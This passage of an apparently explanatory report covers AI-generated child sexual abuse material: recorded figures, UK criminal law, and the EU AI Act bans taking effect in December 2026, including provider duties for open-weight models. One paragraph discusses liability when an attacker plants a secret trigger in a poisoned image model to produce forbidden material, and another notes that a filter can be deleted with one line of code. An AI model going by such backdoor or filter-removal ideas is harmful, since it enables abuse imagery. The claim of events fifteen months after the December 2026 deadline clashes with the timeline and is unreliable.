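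The longer trend is less clear. Henrys (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*, gives a figure of 8,029 images and videos for 2025 and a 14% rise in criminal content. If the 14% refers to AI-generated material, the 2024 total was about 7,000, nearly all still images. The number of still images would then have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again in 2026. These changes may depend partly on where the analysts looked and which reports they received.

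These figures cover only what the analysts found, so the number of images made is probably much higher. The totals also don't separate pictures made with open models from those made with company services, so they don't measure how much of the harm comes from open weights. The videos come from video generators, which raise similar problems but need separate safeguards. None of these figures is evidence of poisoning. They mostly reflect people who set out to make the material, and a filter that its user can delete will not stop them.

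Report Remove, a British service that helps keep intimate images off the web, has received 420 reports so far in 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated a picture of them to make it look explicit. It received 397 in all of 2025.

### The legal response

In the United Kingdom, AI-generated child sexual abuse material is illegal in the same way as photographs of abuse. According to The Free Press Journal, the government has also made it illegal to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute a model adapted for that purpose. Anyone who develops a model designed to produce hyper-realistic abuse material faces up to five years in prison. This approach suits models with public weights because it covers people who alter a model as well as the company that first released it. The IWF wants the government to also require companies to build safer models.

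The European Union added two bans to its AI Act in July 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the European Commission's original proposal contained neither ban. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) confirms that the bans took effect that day.

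The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets different conditions for providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and for deployers, who use one.

- A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to generate the forbidden material. A provider also breaks it if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.
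- A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material. Accidental generation does not count.

The definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* page exclude anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban on use therefore doesn't bind a private person who makes such images at home, although criminal law may. The definitions also count anyone who gives a system away as a provider, so releasing a model for free doesn't avoid the ban.

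A provider's obligations for an open model depend largely on how much tampering it has to anticipate. The second condition for providers applies only if users can get the forbidden material "without requiring significant technical modification". Deleting a filter may take a single line of code, so a developer who relies on a filter alone seems to be in a weak legal position. Fine-tuning a model on new pictures looks more like a significant modification. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, prompt checks and content filters as possible safeguards. It also says that the duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable given how a system was released, including as open source. It is also unclear whether a LoRA file, which does nothing without a model, counts as an AI system. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

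An image service that unknowingly installed a poisoned model would probably not break the ban on use, because it did not intend to generate the material. A developer might argue that nobody could reasonably foresee the effect of a secret trigger. That argument would be much weaker once someone had reported the trigger, since the regulation also requires providers to correct reported misuse. The attacker who planted the trigger to produce forbidden images would have the least defence.

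The bans do not cover many of the harms that filters miss, such as violence and hateful memes. The first ban also excludes cartoonish pictures and realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, says the law followed outrage over Grok's sexualised images, including one of the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini. The ban apparently would not cover a bikini picture that exposes no intimate parts.

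National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep apps that digitally undress people off their services. This may matter more than action against individual developers, because most users find such apps through an app store or a search engine.

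Enforcement began slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.
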